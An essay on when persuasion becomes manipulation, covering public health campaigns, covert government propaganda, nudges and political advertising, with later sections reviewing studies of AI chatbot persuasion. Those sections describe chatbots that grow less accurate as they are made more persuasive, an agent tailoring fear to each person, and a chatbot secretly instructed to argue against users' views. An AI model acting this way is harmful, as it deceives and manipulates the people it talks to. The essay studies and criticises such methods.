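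Because the campaign was nationwide, the researchers could not randomly choose who saw it. They compared similar young people with different levels of exposure, so some hidden difference between them could explain the apparent harm. Such a difference would less easily explain the lack of benefit. The campaign may have gone wrong because constant warnings about a behaviour can suggest that everybody is doing it. GAO observed that teenagers who saw more of the campaign were more likely to think that others used marijuana.

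The drug policy office said that the study was poorly suited to measuring the campaign's impact and that the advertisements had since changed. GAO disagreed about the study and noted that earlier overhauls of the campaign had not produced good results either. It suggested that Congress consider limiting the campaign's funding until the office had credible evidence of success.

Meanwhile, several national surveys showed teenagers' drug use falling, but the evaluators found no evidence that the campaign caused the decline. In 2001 the office had warned against drawing conclusions from such trends before the evaluation was finished. A GAO official later told Youth Today that, once the evaluation began to look bad, the office offered Congress favourable trends as evidence of success. A system rewarded when a national percentage rises could likewise be rewarded for a change it did not cause.

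Other youth campaigns have looked more promising. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) found that young Americans who remembered the national "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke", which the tobacco industry paid for, were more likely to say they would smoke soon. People can remember an advertisement without being influenced by it, so these findings are suggestive at best. But they are a reason to consider the sponsor's interests as well as the campaign's message.

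A mandate to reduce drug use therefore isn't enough to justify a particular set of messages. The agency also needs some evidence that the messages help, and it has to be willing to stop if they don't, because even well-intended advertisements may make teenagers more likely to use drugs.

### Scripts and ready-made news

The campaign also put its messages where viewers would not recognise them. Television networks had to match the government's paid advertising with an equal amount of free airtime, but they could meet part of this obligation by broadcasting programmes with anti-drug storylines, which left them more airtime to sell. Salon's *The quiet death of prime-time propaganda* (2001) put the value to the networks at about $25 million. The arrangement involved popular series such as "ER", and the drug policy office ended it in May 2001.

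A professor who had helped design the campaign told Salon that such messages work because viewers absorbed in a good story don't feel that anyone is trying to change their minds, so they argue back less. He meant this as a point in favour of the method, but if manipulation means getting around a person's ability to respond to reasons, he comes close to admitting that the method is manipulative. A drama about addiction can teach people a lot, and writers have every right to produce one. But here the government was paying for a message whose advantage was that viewers resisted it less.

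Network officials told Congress that they had shown finished scripts to the drug policy office but had never altered them to earn more, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The American broadcasting regulator took no action against the networks (FCC, 2000). Its rules require broadcasters to name a sponsor only if somebody has paid or promised to pay for a broadcast, and the office approved the credit after a programme first aired. The FCC said that the networks must in future name the sponsor when they air repeats that they know will earn credit. It also quoted the principle behind the rules, that audiences "are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded."

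The government's auditors were tougher on a different part of the campaign. The drug policy office had produced complete television news reports, with hired narrators and scripted introductions for local newsreaders. The reports ran on nearly 300 stations and reached 22 million households. Viewers did not know the reports came from the drug policy office, though the stations did. The auditors ruled in GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2005) that the reports were "covert propaganda" and broke a ban on unauthorised government publicity that Congress had renewed every year since 1951.

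The office argued that Congress had told it to influence attitudes and had allowed it to use various media. GAO's *Reconsideration of B-303495* records that two House committee chairmen made a similar argument when they asked GAO to withdraw the ruling. But in an earlier case about Medicare, GAO had held that authority to inform the public doesn't include authority to send out unattributed news. The violation was concealing the source, so GAO did not have to find any false statements.

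This is a sensible limit on what a mandate allows, because the public can hold an agency to account only for messages that it knows the agency sent. If officials may hide their part in a campaign, the mandate is also a much weaker justification, since voters can't object to what they don't know about.

### May a health agency frighten people?

On 22 March 2020, a group of behavioural scientists advising the British government produced a paper called *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures*. It suggested raising the sense of personal threat among complacent people, "using hard-hitting emotional messaging". Laura Dodsworth attacked this approach in her book *A State of Fear* (2021), which reports that one member of the group told her that using fear to control people was unethical. Defenders reply that the danger was real, that hospitals were close to being overwhelmed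 and that alarm was a reasonable response. They can also point out that the paper recommended telling people what they could do to reduce the threat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists heightening someone's fear among tactics that people might reasonably call manipulative. But on the trickery view, raising fear is manipulative when the fear is out of proportion to the risk. The British advice was meant to raise fear among people who felt safe, and the paper itself suggested that some might feel that way because few people in their demographic group were dying. For a healthy 20-year-old, the belief that he was safe was fairly accurate. Making him more afraid for himself would have made his beliefs less accurate, even if it kept him at home.

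The paper also proposed an honest alternative, in which the government appeals to the young man's duty to protect others, since he might infect his grandmother. This gives him a good reason that applies to him, but it may persuade fewer people. If it does, the government has to decide whether it is willing to frighten people into doing the right thing. Some would say yes in an emergency, but the government should then describe this as an exception with a time limit and not claim that it was only informing people.

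An AI agent makes the use of fear harder to control because it can find out how frightened each person needs to be for a message to work. A poster shows everyone the same picture, but an agent could send a mild message to one parent and a terrifying one to her neighbour, although their children face the same risk.

### The Pentagon's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

In 2024, Reuters uncovered an American military operation that used fear for no health purpose. From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the military used fake social media accounts to turn people in several countries against Chinese medical aid. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that impersonated Filipinos, in an investigation that Interaksyon published in the Philippines as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The accounts told readers not to trust China's masks, tests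 or vaccine. The vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac was the first to become available in the Philippines and the main one for about a year.

The military used a different fear to target Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, choosing its message for the effect it would have on them. Its accounts spread the claim that the Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and so might break Islamic law. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products, and many religious authorities said a vaccine containing them would be permissible anyway because it saved lives.

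At least six senior American diplomats objected. A senior officer involved in the programme told Reuters that his colleagues had not considered it from a public health perspective and wanted to "drag China through the mud". The Pentagon pointed out that China had been running its own disinformation campaign, which falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. But the people who might die without a vaccine were Filipinos, who had no part in the dispute.

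In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. Nobody knows how much the operation contributed to this. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts, and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine. The Pentagon admitted "missteps" in a document to the Philippine government, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The Express Tribune reported that the Pentagon also described the campaign there as "misaligned with our priorities", which understates how serious it is to discourage people from getting vaccinated during a pandemic.

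None of the usual justifications for a health campaign applied. The military had no mandate from the people it was influencing, it exposed them and their neighbours to a greater risk of disease, and it posed as ordinary Filipinos. Some of the doubts it raised about Sinovac's vaccine had a factual basis, since the vaccine proved less effective than Pfizer's or Moderna's. But even if the accounts had posted only accurate trial results, the operation would have been deceptive, because readers would have thought they were hearing from fellow Filipinos with no stake in the matter.

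### Leaving out the doubts

Even an ordinary campaign can mislead people through its choice of true facts. No poster can include every side effect and confidence interval, so an agency has to simplify, and officials may be tempted to leave out any doubt that could put people off. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would matter to the person's decision. By that test, a campaign can leave out how the statisticians adjusted for age, but young men need to hear about a heart complication that mainly affects them.

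Officials sometimes adjust their scientific estimates to suit public opinion. In December 2020, Anthony Fauci, then the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, told *The New York Times* that he had gradually raised his public estimate of how many people needed immunity to stop the virus. He did so partly because of new science and partly because surveys showed that more Americans were willing to be vaccinated. The true figure was very uncertain and all the numbers he gave were defensible, but people who heard them could not have known that they were based partly on surveys of public opinion.

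The best argument for withholding bad news from the public is that candour can lead to deaths. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it reduced trust. An agency that hides bad news may therefore lose trust without getting more people vaccinated.

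The damage can spread well beyond the original message. The CIA once ran a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. When people found out, the backlash hit an unrelated polio campaign and included attacks on health workers, according to Interaksyon's report of the Reuters investigation. Such trust is hard to rebuild with publicity. The vaccine advertisers that Athey and colleagues studied did not, on average, increase people's trust in them, and only about 37% of people gave a favourable answer to begin with. A six-month target for one vaccine does not measure how the campaign affects people's trust in the next vaccine.

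### Talking to an AI about vaccines

A conversation with a chatbot could solve some of these problems. A worried parent can ask about her own child's allergy and challenge the answer, which is much closer to rational persuasion than an advertisement is. Early trials have had mixed results. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou et al., 2025) reports a trial in China with 2,671 parents who had daughters in middle school. Within two weeks, 7.1% of the girls whose parents had access to the chatbot had received or booked a vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, compared with 1.8% of the others.

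The others had received only the usual care, so the trial could not show whether a good leaflet would have done the same. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues made that comparison in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), with 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents who spent three minutes with a chatbot scored 7 to 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for intention to have their child vaccinated against HPV than parents who received no message. But official health material worked at least as well, and its effect lasted at least 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded by the 15-day follow-up.

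The accuracy of such conversations depends on what their developers reward. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI argue with people who believed conspiracy theories, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled AI claims true and one misleading. The methods Hackenburg and colleagues used to make chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Whatever its intentions, a health agency that trains its chatbot to raise a safety rating is using the second approach.

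A chatbot campaign would also be much harder to check. The auditors who examined the anti-drug campaign's publicity could watch all eight video news releases in question, but a chatbot may hold a million private conversations, all different. An agency could accept that difficulty if conversations saved many lives that leaflets could not. If a leaflet works just as well, and everyone can read it, the agency should start with the leaflet and use the chatbot to answer parents' remaining questions.

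## When is a nudge acceptable?

A health agency that wants more people vaccinated can sometimes use a nudge instead of persuasion, such as booking every patient an appointment they can cancel. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudges famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Calorie labels, text message reminders and fruit at eye level in a cafeteria are also nudges, but they work differently, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

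### How three common nudges work

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 200 studies and sorts nudges into those that rearrange people's options, those that change the information people get about those options, and those that help people carry out their own intentions, as reminders do.

A default rearranges the options by setting what happens to people who do nothing. Some European countries treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object, while others require donors to sign up. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison in which registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in the countries that presume consent. People may stay with a default because opting out takes effort, because they put it off, or because they take the default as a recommendation.

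Framing changes how a fact is described, as when a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die. The first wording draws the patient's attention to recovery and the second to death, and she may not work out the other figure from the one she hears.

In a social norm message, the sender tells people what others do or approve of. Mertens and colleagues describe a trial with more than 600,000 American households, in which those that regularly received a letter comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours cut it by 2% on average, about as much as a short-term price rise of 11% to 20% would have achieved. Such letters inform people who have misjudged what is normal and appeal to the wish to fit in. A sender can mislead without lying by choosing the comparison group. Suppose 62% of adults call a vaccine safe, but 90% of pensioners do. An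 agency that quoted only the pensioners' figure to a 30-year-old could lead him to think that more adults call the vaccine safe than actually do.

### Changing behaviour and changing beliefs

Defaults mainly change what people do. The 60-point gap does not show that people in presumed-consent countries think better of organ donation, and some of them may not know they are on the register. Automatic appointments, like the vaccination van at the factory gate, could raise vaccination without changing the 62%.

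Framing and norm messages influence behaviour by changing what people think. The surgeon's wording affects how dangerous the operation seems, and a norm message is meant to change the reader's beliefs about other people. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) analysed 89 trials of norm messages about health, with 85,759 participants. They complain that too few studies measured whether the messages changed readers' beliefs about what is normal. When a message fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether readers disbelieved it or believed it and did nothing.

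A default can be easier to resist than a misleading frame. A woman who finds an unwanted appointment in her diary can judge it by her own opinion of the vaccine, which the clinic has not changed. A misleading frame changes the opinion she would use to resist it. However, a default can also decide something she never considered, which is a serious drawback when the decision concerns her body. The hypothetical vaccine agent, whose target is a survey answer, would gain little from defaults because they need not change what anyone thinks. Frames and norm messages would be more useful for that target.

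### Does it matter that some influence is unavoidable?

Defenders of nudging point out that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. A surgeon describing an operation has to give either the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, one must come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Defenders argue that since these decisions will influence people anyway, choosing the influence on purpose can't be manipulative.

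The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway car and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this push.

The reply shows that a deliberate influence needs its own justification, but not that one is hard to find. Jones acted badly largely because he harmed his rival for his own gain, whereas a manager who puts fruit at eye level may be doing customers a favour. Defenders also tend to understate how many alternatives there are. The surgeon can give both figures, and a clinic can ask each patient for a yes or a no without presuming either answer.

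### Could the nudger admit to it?

Thaler and Sunstein propose a publicity test, taken from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. A surgeon could apply the same test. If she would be embarrassed to tell her patient, "I quoted the survival rate because the death rate would have put you off", she should reconsider. The test does less to restrain people who are not easily embarrassed. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson objected that it is imprecise, and some governments will happily defend very manipulative policies.

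It also leaves open how much the nudger has to disclose. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished between being open about a kind of nudge and making each instance detectable. Suppose a government announced that it would insert subliminal health messages into television programmes. Viewers would know about the policy but couldn't spot the messages on the screen. Bovens's stricter requirement is that a watchful person should be able, in principle, to detect each nudge. A customer who looks around the cafeteria can see where the fruit is, and a patient who hears a survival rate can work out the death rate. But someone who receives a message that software chose for her can't see what it sent to her neighbour, however watchful she is.

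Nudges can still influence people who have been told about them, although critics often say that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked participants to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a default answer, and the researchers told participants about it either beforehand or afterwards, when they could still revise their choices. The default still influenced them. *Defaults at Work*, a field study of standing desks, cites several other experiments in which disclosing a nudge's presence, mechanism or goal did not significantly weaken it.

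These findings help defenders of defaults because they show that defaults can work without secrecy. But they also suggest that disclosure may not protect people as much as some had hoped. If a warning barely changes what people do, they may have understood the nudge and been content to follow it, or they may have been unable to resist it.

Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Emotion Beyond Bias* that how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. That suggests many people who follow a nudge are content to do so. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) asked 1,518 British people whether they would consent to a nudge, then made donating to a charity of their choice the default regardless of their answers. The default worked equally well on people who had refused,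 but nudging them against their wishes lowered their welfare. The two results are compatible because someone can like the charity and still resent the method, so an agency can't assume that people who follow a nudge have no objection to it.

### Who controls the decision?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that nudges reduce people's autonomy when they exploit flaws in reasoning, even if they leave every option open. They understand autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and choices. Disclosing the nudge does not fully answer this objection. The patient who agreed to the operation after hearing "90% survive" was free to refuse, but the surgeon had steered how she weighed the risk. A clear calorie label is much less troubling because it gives people information they can reason with.

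A surgeon who deliberately chooses the wording may put the patient under another person's direction, which an accident of wording wouldn't do. That is a difference even if she was no more in control before the surgeon thought about wording, since some frame would have affected her anyway. Capasso's *Manipulation as digital invasion* develops a similar concern using republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices and they don't control that power. Capasso concludes that transparency alone can't make a digital nudge acceptable, because people also need some way to check, contest and resist it.

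The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wilkinson, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, and Sunstein among the philosophers who think some nudges are manipulative but can still be justified. Consent is one possible justification. Wilkinson argued in 2013 that manipulation does not reduce someone's autonomy if she has agreed to it, as when she asks a trainer to use whatever tricks will get her to exercise. A clinic could similarly let patients permanently opt out of automatic booking. An agency that puts up a poster can't offer that choice, so it would have to argue that the benefit outweighs the manipulation.

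### Should companies face the same criteria?

Critics of nudging usually have governments in mind, but supermarkets also arrange their shelves to influence customers, and manufacturers often pay for the best positions. In *The Manipulation of Choice* (2013), Mark White argued that manipulation by a business is less objectionable than manipulation by a government, because customers who dislike a shop's methods can go elsewhere and the shop doesn't claim to know what is good for them. He also argued that people expect sales tricks and guard against them, whereas they expect better of their government.

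These are not very convincing reasons for separate criteria. If placing fruit at eye level in a public hospital is manipulative, so is placing crisps at eye level in a shop. A customer can leave only if she notices the trick and can find a shop that doesn't use it. It is also odd to fault officials for trying to help her while excusing a company that was trying to profit at her expense. Her wariness doesn't excuse the company either, just as a buyer's alertness doesn't excuse Klenk's car salesman.

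The same criteria can still lead to different verdicts. The hospital could easily put up a sign explaining that it wants visitors to eat more fruit, while the shop might hesitate to announce that the crisps are there because their manufacturer paid the most. There is a case for stricter oversight of public nudges, because governments have powers that shops lack and citizens can't switch to another health ministry. But removing a public nudge may leave people with a commercial one instead.

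### How well do nudges work?

Mertens and colleagues first reported that nudges had an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which later versions of the paper give as 0.43. Defaults had the largest average effect, at 0.62, while about 15% of nudges seemed likely to backfire. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful studies are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. Adjusting for moderate bias reduced the average effect to 0.31.

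Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered that much too generous. They combined several statistical models of publication bias and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The estimate was 0.00 for nudges that provide information, 0.01 for those that support people's intentions, and 0.12 for those that rearrange the options, including defaults. The range for this last group, 0 to 0.43, was too wide to settle whether such nudges work.

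Readers can easily take the paper's title to mean more than its results support. In its main calculation, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero average. The effects also varied so much that some nudges may work well even if the average is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the correction. The models assume that the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. But 91% of the observed effects are positive, so a model centred near zero implies that researchers obtained many negative results and left them unpublished. They may have, but the same pattern would appear if most nudges helped slightly, a few helped a lot and hardly any did harm. The published results can't show which explanation is right. A method that uses only the positive results, and so avoids the symmetry assumption, estimated their average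 at 0.37, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.60.

A complete set of trials is more informative than any correction for publication bias. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States and analysed 126 of them, covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

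A single strange result can also shift the average. The research methods blog Data Colada highlighted a study in which telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones apparently raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. Without that paper, the academic average falls from 8.7 points to 6.4.

The government figure is probably the best guide to what an ordinary reminder or redesigned letter will do. It does not cover defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos excluded. It also gives little reason to expect much from norm messages about health, whose small average effect disappeared when Papakonstantinou and colleagues corrected for publication bias. Most of this research measures behaviour, so the vaccine agency can learn little from it about how much a nudge could change its 62%.

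### What small effects change morally

Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, argues that weak effects count against nudging. A less effective nudge has less benefit to outweigh whatever is wrong with it, but some of the wrongs remain just as serious. A nudge that fails may still have been hidden from the person it targeted, and a doctor who owes her patient the whole truth still owes it if her wording does not affect the patient's decision.

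Dung argues that as a nudge gets weaker, its harm probably falls by less than its benefit, though he grants that his argument is not conclusive. He partly accepts the objection that a weak nudge threatens autonomy less because it is easy to resist. He agrees that a government that tries to impose its values on citizens and fails does less harm than one that succeeds, but he thinks there is still something wrong with trying.

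The reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on some people. If a government sends a letter to a million people and raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, about 14,000 more people act than would have otherwise. The letter may have decided the matter for them. If it did so by misleading them, that is no less objectionable because most other recipients ignored it.

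None of this is an argument against a cheap, honest nudge. A tax office that already has to send a letter spends almost nothing extra by making it clearer, and 14,000 extra payments would be an excellent return. A misleading letter with the same result would be much harder to defend, because the office would have tried to mislead a million people to get those payments.

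## Where does political campaigning become manipulation?

People accept methods from political parties that would count against a health agency. A campaign advertisement shows the candidate at her best, leaves out her failures and adds stirring music. It is meant to raise a measured attitude, usually the share of people who say they will vote for her. Yet few voters feel manipulated by it, and a democracy could hardly work if nobody tried to win votes.

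### Why voters accept open partisanship

One reason is that viewers know a party's advertisement comes from people who want the party to win, so they can allow for its bias, much as jurors do during a defence lawyer's closing speech. A health agency presents itself as an impartial expert, and people who trust it as one don't make that allowance. This reason no longer applies if a campaign conceals its role by using fake accounts or an invented citizens' group.

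Rival campaigns can also supply facts that an advertisement leaves out. If a governor boasts that unemployment has fallen, her opponent can point out that wages have fallen as well. An advertisement doesn't have to be balanced as long as voters hear from both sides. But that requires an opponent who knows what the governor has been saying and has enough money to reach voters.

Someone who regrets her vote can also vote the other way in a few years. This is less reassuring in a referendum on independence, because a country may never get the chance to reverse the result, so there is a case for holding campaigners to stricter standards there.

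Elections also involve questions that no expert can settle for everyone, such as how heavily a country ought to tax the rich. No agency can discover the answer in the way that regulators can find out whether a vaccine damages the heart. A party may therefore aim for 55% support for its tax plan, but a tax office that did the same would be overstepping its role.

None of this excuses lying. A rival can rebut a lie, but many voters will never hear the rebuttal, and those who do must decide whom to believe.

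### Goodin's test and Dowding's conditions

In his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, Robert Goodin counts an influence as manipulation only if it is deceptive and goes against the target's "putative will", meaning the choice she would have made without it. Noggle (2021) sets out and criticises this test in *Manipulation in Politics*.

The question about the putative will is less useful for identifying manipulation than it seems. Any argument that changes a voter's mind leads her to a choice she would not otherwise have made, so honest persuasion meets this condition as easily as trickery does. The condition also fails to cover a campaign that lies to people who would have voted for it anyway. In practice, whether influence counts as manipulation depends almost entirely on whether it is deceptive.

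Noggle doubts that manipulation always involves deception. His example is the "Daisy" advertisement, which Lyndon Johnson's campaign used against Barry Goldwater in 1964. A small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb explodes, and a voice insinuates that Goldwater might start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic example of manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive about its appeal to fear. Goodin could answer that the advertisement was deceptive if it made war seem much more likely under Goldwater than it was. That seems right, but to tell whether it did, someone has to compare the fear with the facts, as with the story of the sick child.

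Keith Dowding starts instead from what the campaigner believes and feels. In papers from 2016 and 2018, he set out conditions under which persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative. The reasons that persuade the voter must be the ones that persuaded the campaigner. The campaigner must be trying to find the truth or reach a real agreement, and must be willing to change his own mind. He must feel any emotion he expresses, and feel it for the same reason the voter does. Noggle gives the example of a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may one day vote for the other party. If he frightens voters by portraying immigrants as criminals, he breaks the last condition, because he fears immigration for a different reason than they do.

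Persuasion that meets Dowding's conditions is certainly not manipulation, but persuasion that fails them may also be legitimate. If every failure counted as manipulation, most campaigning would qualify, because hardly any campaign manager is open to being persuaded to stop supporting the candidate.

### A true but one-sided advertisement

Suppose a challenger's advertisement correctly says that hospital waiting lists have grown by 20% since the governor took office. It does not mention that they grew by 35% in the neighbouring states, where other parties are in charge.

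Whether the advertisement is manipulative under Goodin's test depends on whether an omission can deceive. The advertisement contains no false statement, but many viewers will conclude that the governor has run the hospitals badly. If the challenger's staff know the other figures, think that conclusion is false and want viewers to reach it anyway, the advertisement is deceptive. If they honestly think the governor should have done better than her neighbours, they are presenting their side of the argument and leaving her to answer it.

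Dowding's conditions raise the separate question of why the challenger chose to talk about hospitals. She may be running because she wants lower taxes, but talking about waiting lists because they polled well. She would then be giving voters a reason that isn't her own, and would not meet those conditions even if she included the neighbouring states' figures.

This condition seems too strict. A candidate who has never farmed can tell farmers, "You will keep your subsidy under my plan," without caring much about the subsidy herself. She has given them a true and relevant reason, and they can see why she is giving it. It would be wrong for her to pretend that farming brought her into politics. A more plausible version of the condition would let campaigners offer reasons they don't share, as long as they think these are good reasons for the voter and don't pretend to be moved by them.

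Manipulation is harder to identify when a campaign appeals to emotion. In the 1988 presidential election, the "Willie Horton" advertisement attacked Michael Dukakis with the story of a Black man, convicted of murder, who committed further violent crimes after Massachusetts let him out of prison on temporary leave while Dukakis was governor. The crimes were real, but one case doesn't show how often prisoners on leave commit crimes. An advertiser who counts on racial prejudice to make the danger seem greater is relying on a fear that he may not share and that the facts don't support.

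Goodin's and Dowding's approaches both depend on examining somebody's beliefs, but Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a single advertisement. The copywriter may believe every word while the strategist knows that some of it is false. If an AI agent writes the advertisement, there may be nobody who ever accepted or rejected the reasons in it. A campaign could deal with this by making one person responsible for approving each message and asking her whether she thinks it gives voters a good reason.

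### Testing messages and choosing audiences

Campaigns already optimise a measured attitude with the same kind of randomised comparison as a brand lift survey. They test advertisements on an online survey panel, ask people how they intend to vote, and spend their money on whichever produced the largest difference. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and co-authors analysed a large archive of such tests by American campaigns. Some advertisements worked better than others, but popular theories of persuasion did little to predict which ones. Campaigns that can afford to test their advertisements therefore have an advantage.

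Testing two honest messages to see which one people find more convincing is not manipulative. But a test, like the vaccine agent's loop, ranks messages only by their effect, so before testing, a campaign should discard any argument that nobody on its staff accepts.

In microtargeting, a campaign uses data about people to send them different messages, instead of sending everyone the same winning advertisement. In 2023, Ben Tappin and co-authors estimated how much persuasion this could add and found that it varied by issue. According to the summary by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, targeted and randomly chosen messages both changed opinions on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only the targeted messages had a clear effect on opinions about an immigration policy.

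AI has not so far made personal data much more useful for persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots each participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point with any method.

The stronger objection to microtargeting is that it keeps rivals from answering. Suppose the challenger tells pensioners that she will protect hospital spending and tells young professionals that she will cut taxes, without mentioning the trade-off to either group. Each message might be true. But the governor can't point out the trade-off if she has seen neither message, and a pensioner who has seen only one can't notice it. A campaign that published all its messages would largely meet this objection,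 unless an AI agent had written more of them than anybody could read.

### How chatbots persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", which involves asking sympathetic questions about someone's experiences. The best strategy, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than that simple instruction. Many people had expected persuasive AI to work by finding each person's psychological weak spots rather than by supplying evidence.

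A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Strategies that put more checkable claims into the conversation tended to be more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

This would be good news if the facts were right, since rational persuasion is supposed to involve giving people facts, but many of them were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o used the strategy of supplying information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers also estimated that a conversation combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by about 16 points and contain about 22 checkable claims. Nearly 30% of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study.

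The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model asked for 22 facts about a local tax simply runs out of true ones. If so, a campaign could insist on accuracy and lose little persuasiveness, so it would have little excuse not to. A campaign manager who used the most persuasive settings anyway would know that roughly three claims in ten were wrong, without knowing which. She would be reckless about whether voters were hearing the truth, even if she wasn't exactly lying.

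### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Like the 2025 study, the first three measured shifts in agreement with British policy proposals, but some participants exchanged text messages with a human persuader instead of an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on research. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

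The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points, although a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters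 disappeared.

This finding matters for whether such persuasion is rational. A person who hears 37 claims may be more likely to come across the one argument that matters to her, in which case she has been given a good reason. Or she may mistakenly take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data. People were bad at spotting false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

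In the fourth experiment, the AI's advantage extended to decisions about small amounts of real money. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A campaign using such conversations would have to hold them close to election day, when rivals have the least time to reply.

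### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the AI was obviously trying to change people's minds. It would be more sinister if the company behind a popular chatbot secretly told it to favour one side, as some suspected when xAI's Grok began bringing up South African politics unprompted in 2025. Velez and colleagues tested how well a subtle version of this would work.

Researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on a universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation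 with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have moved it by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

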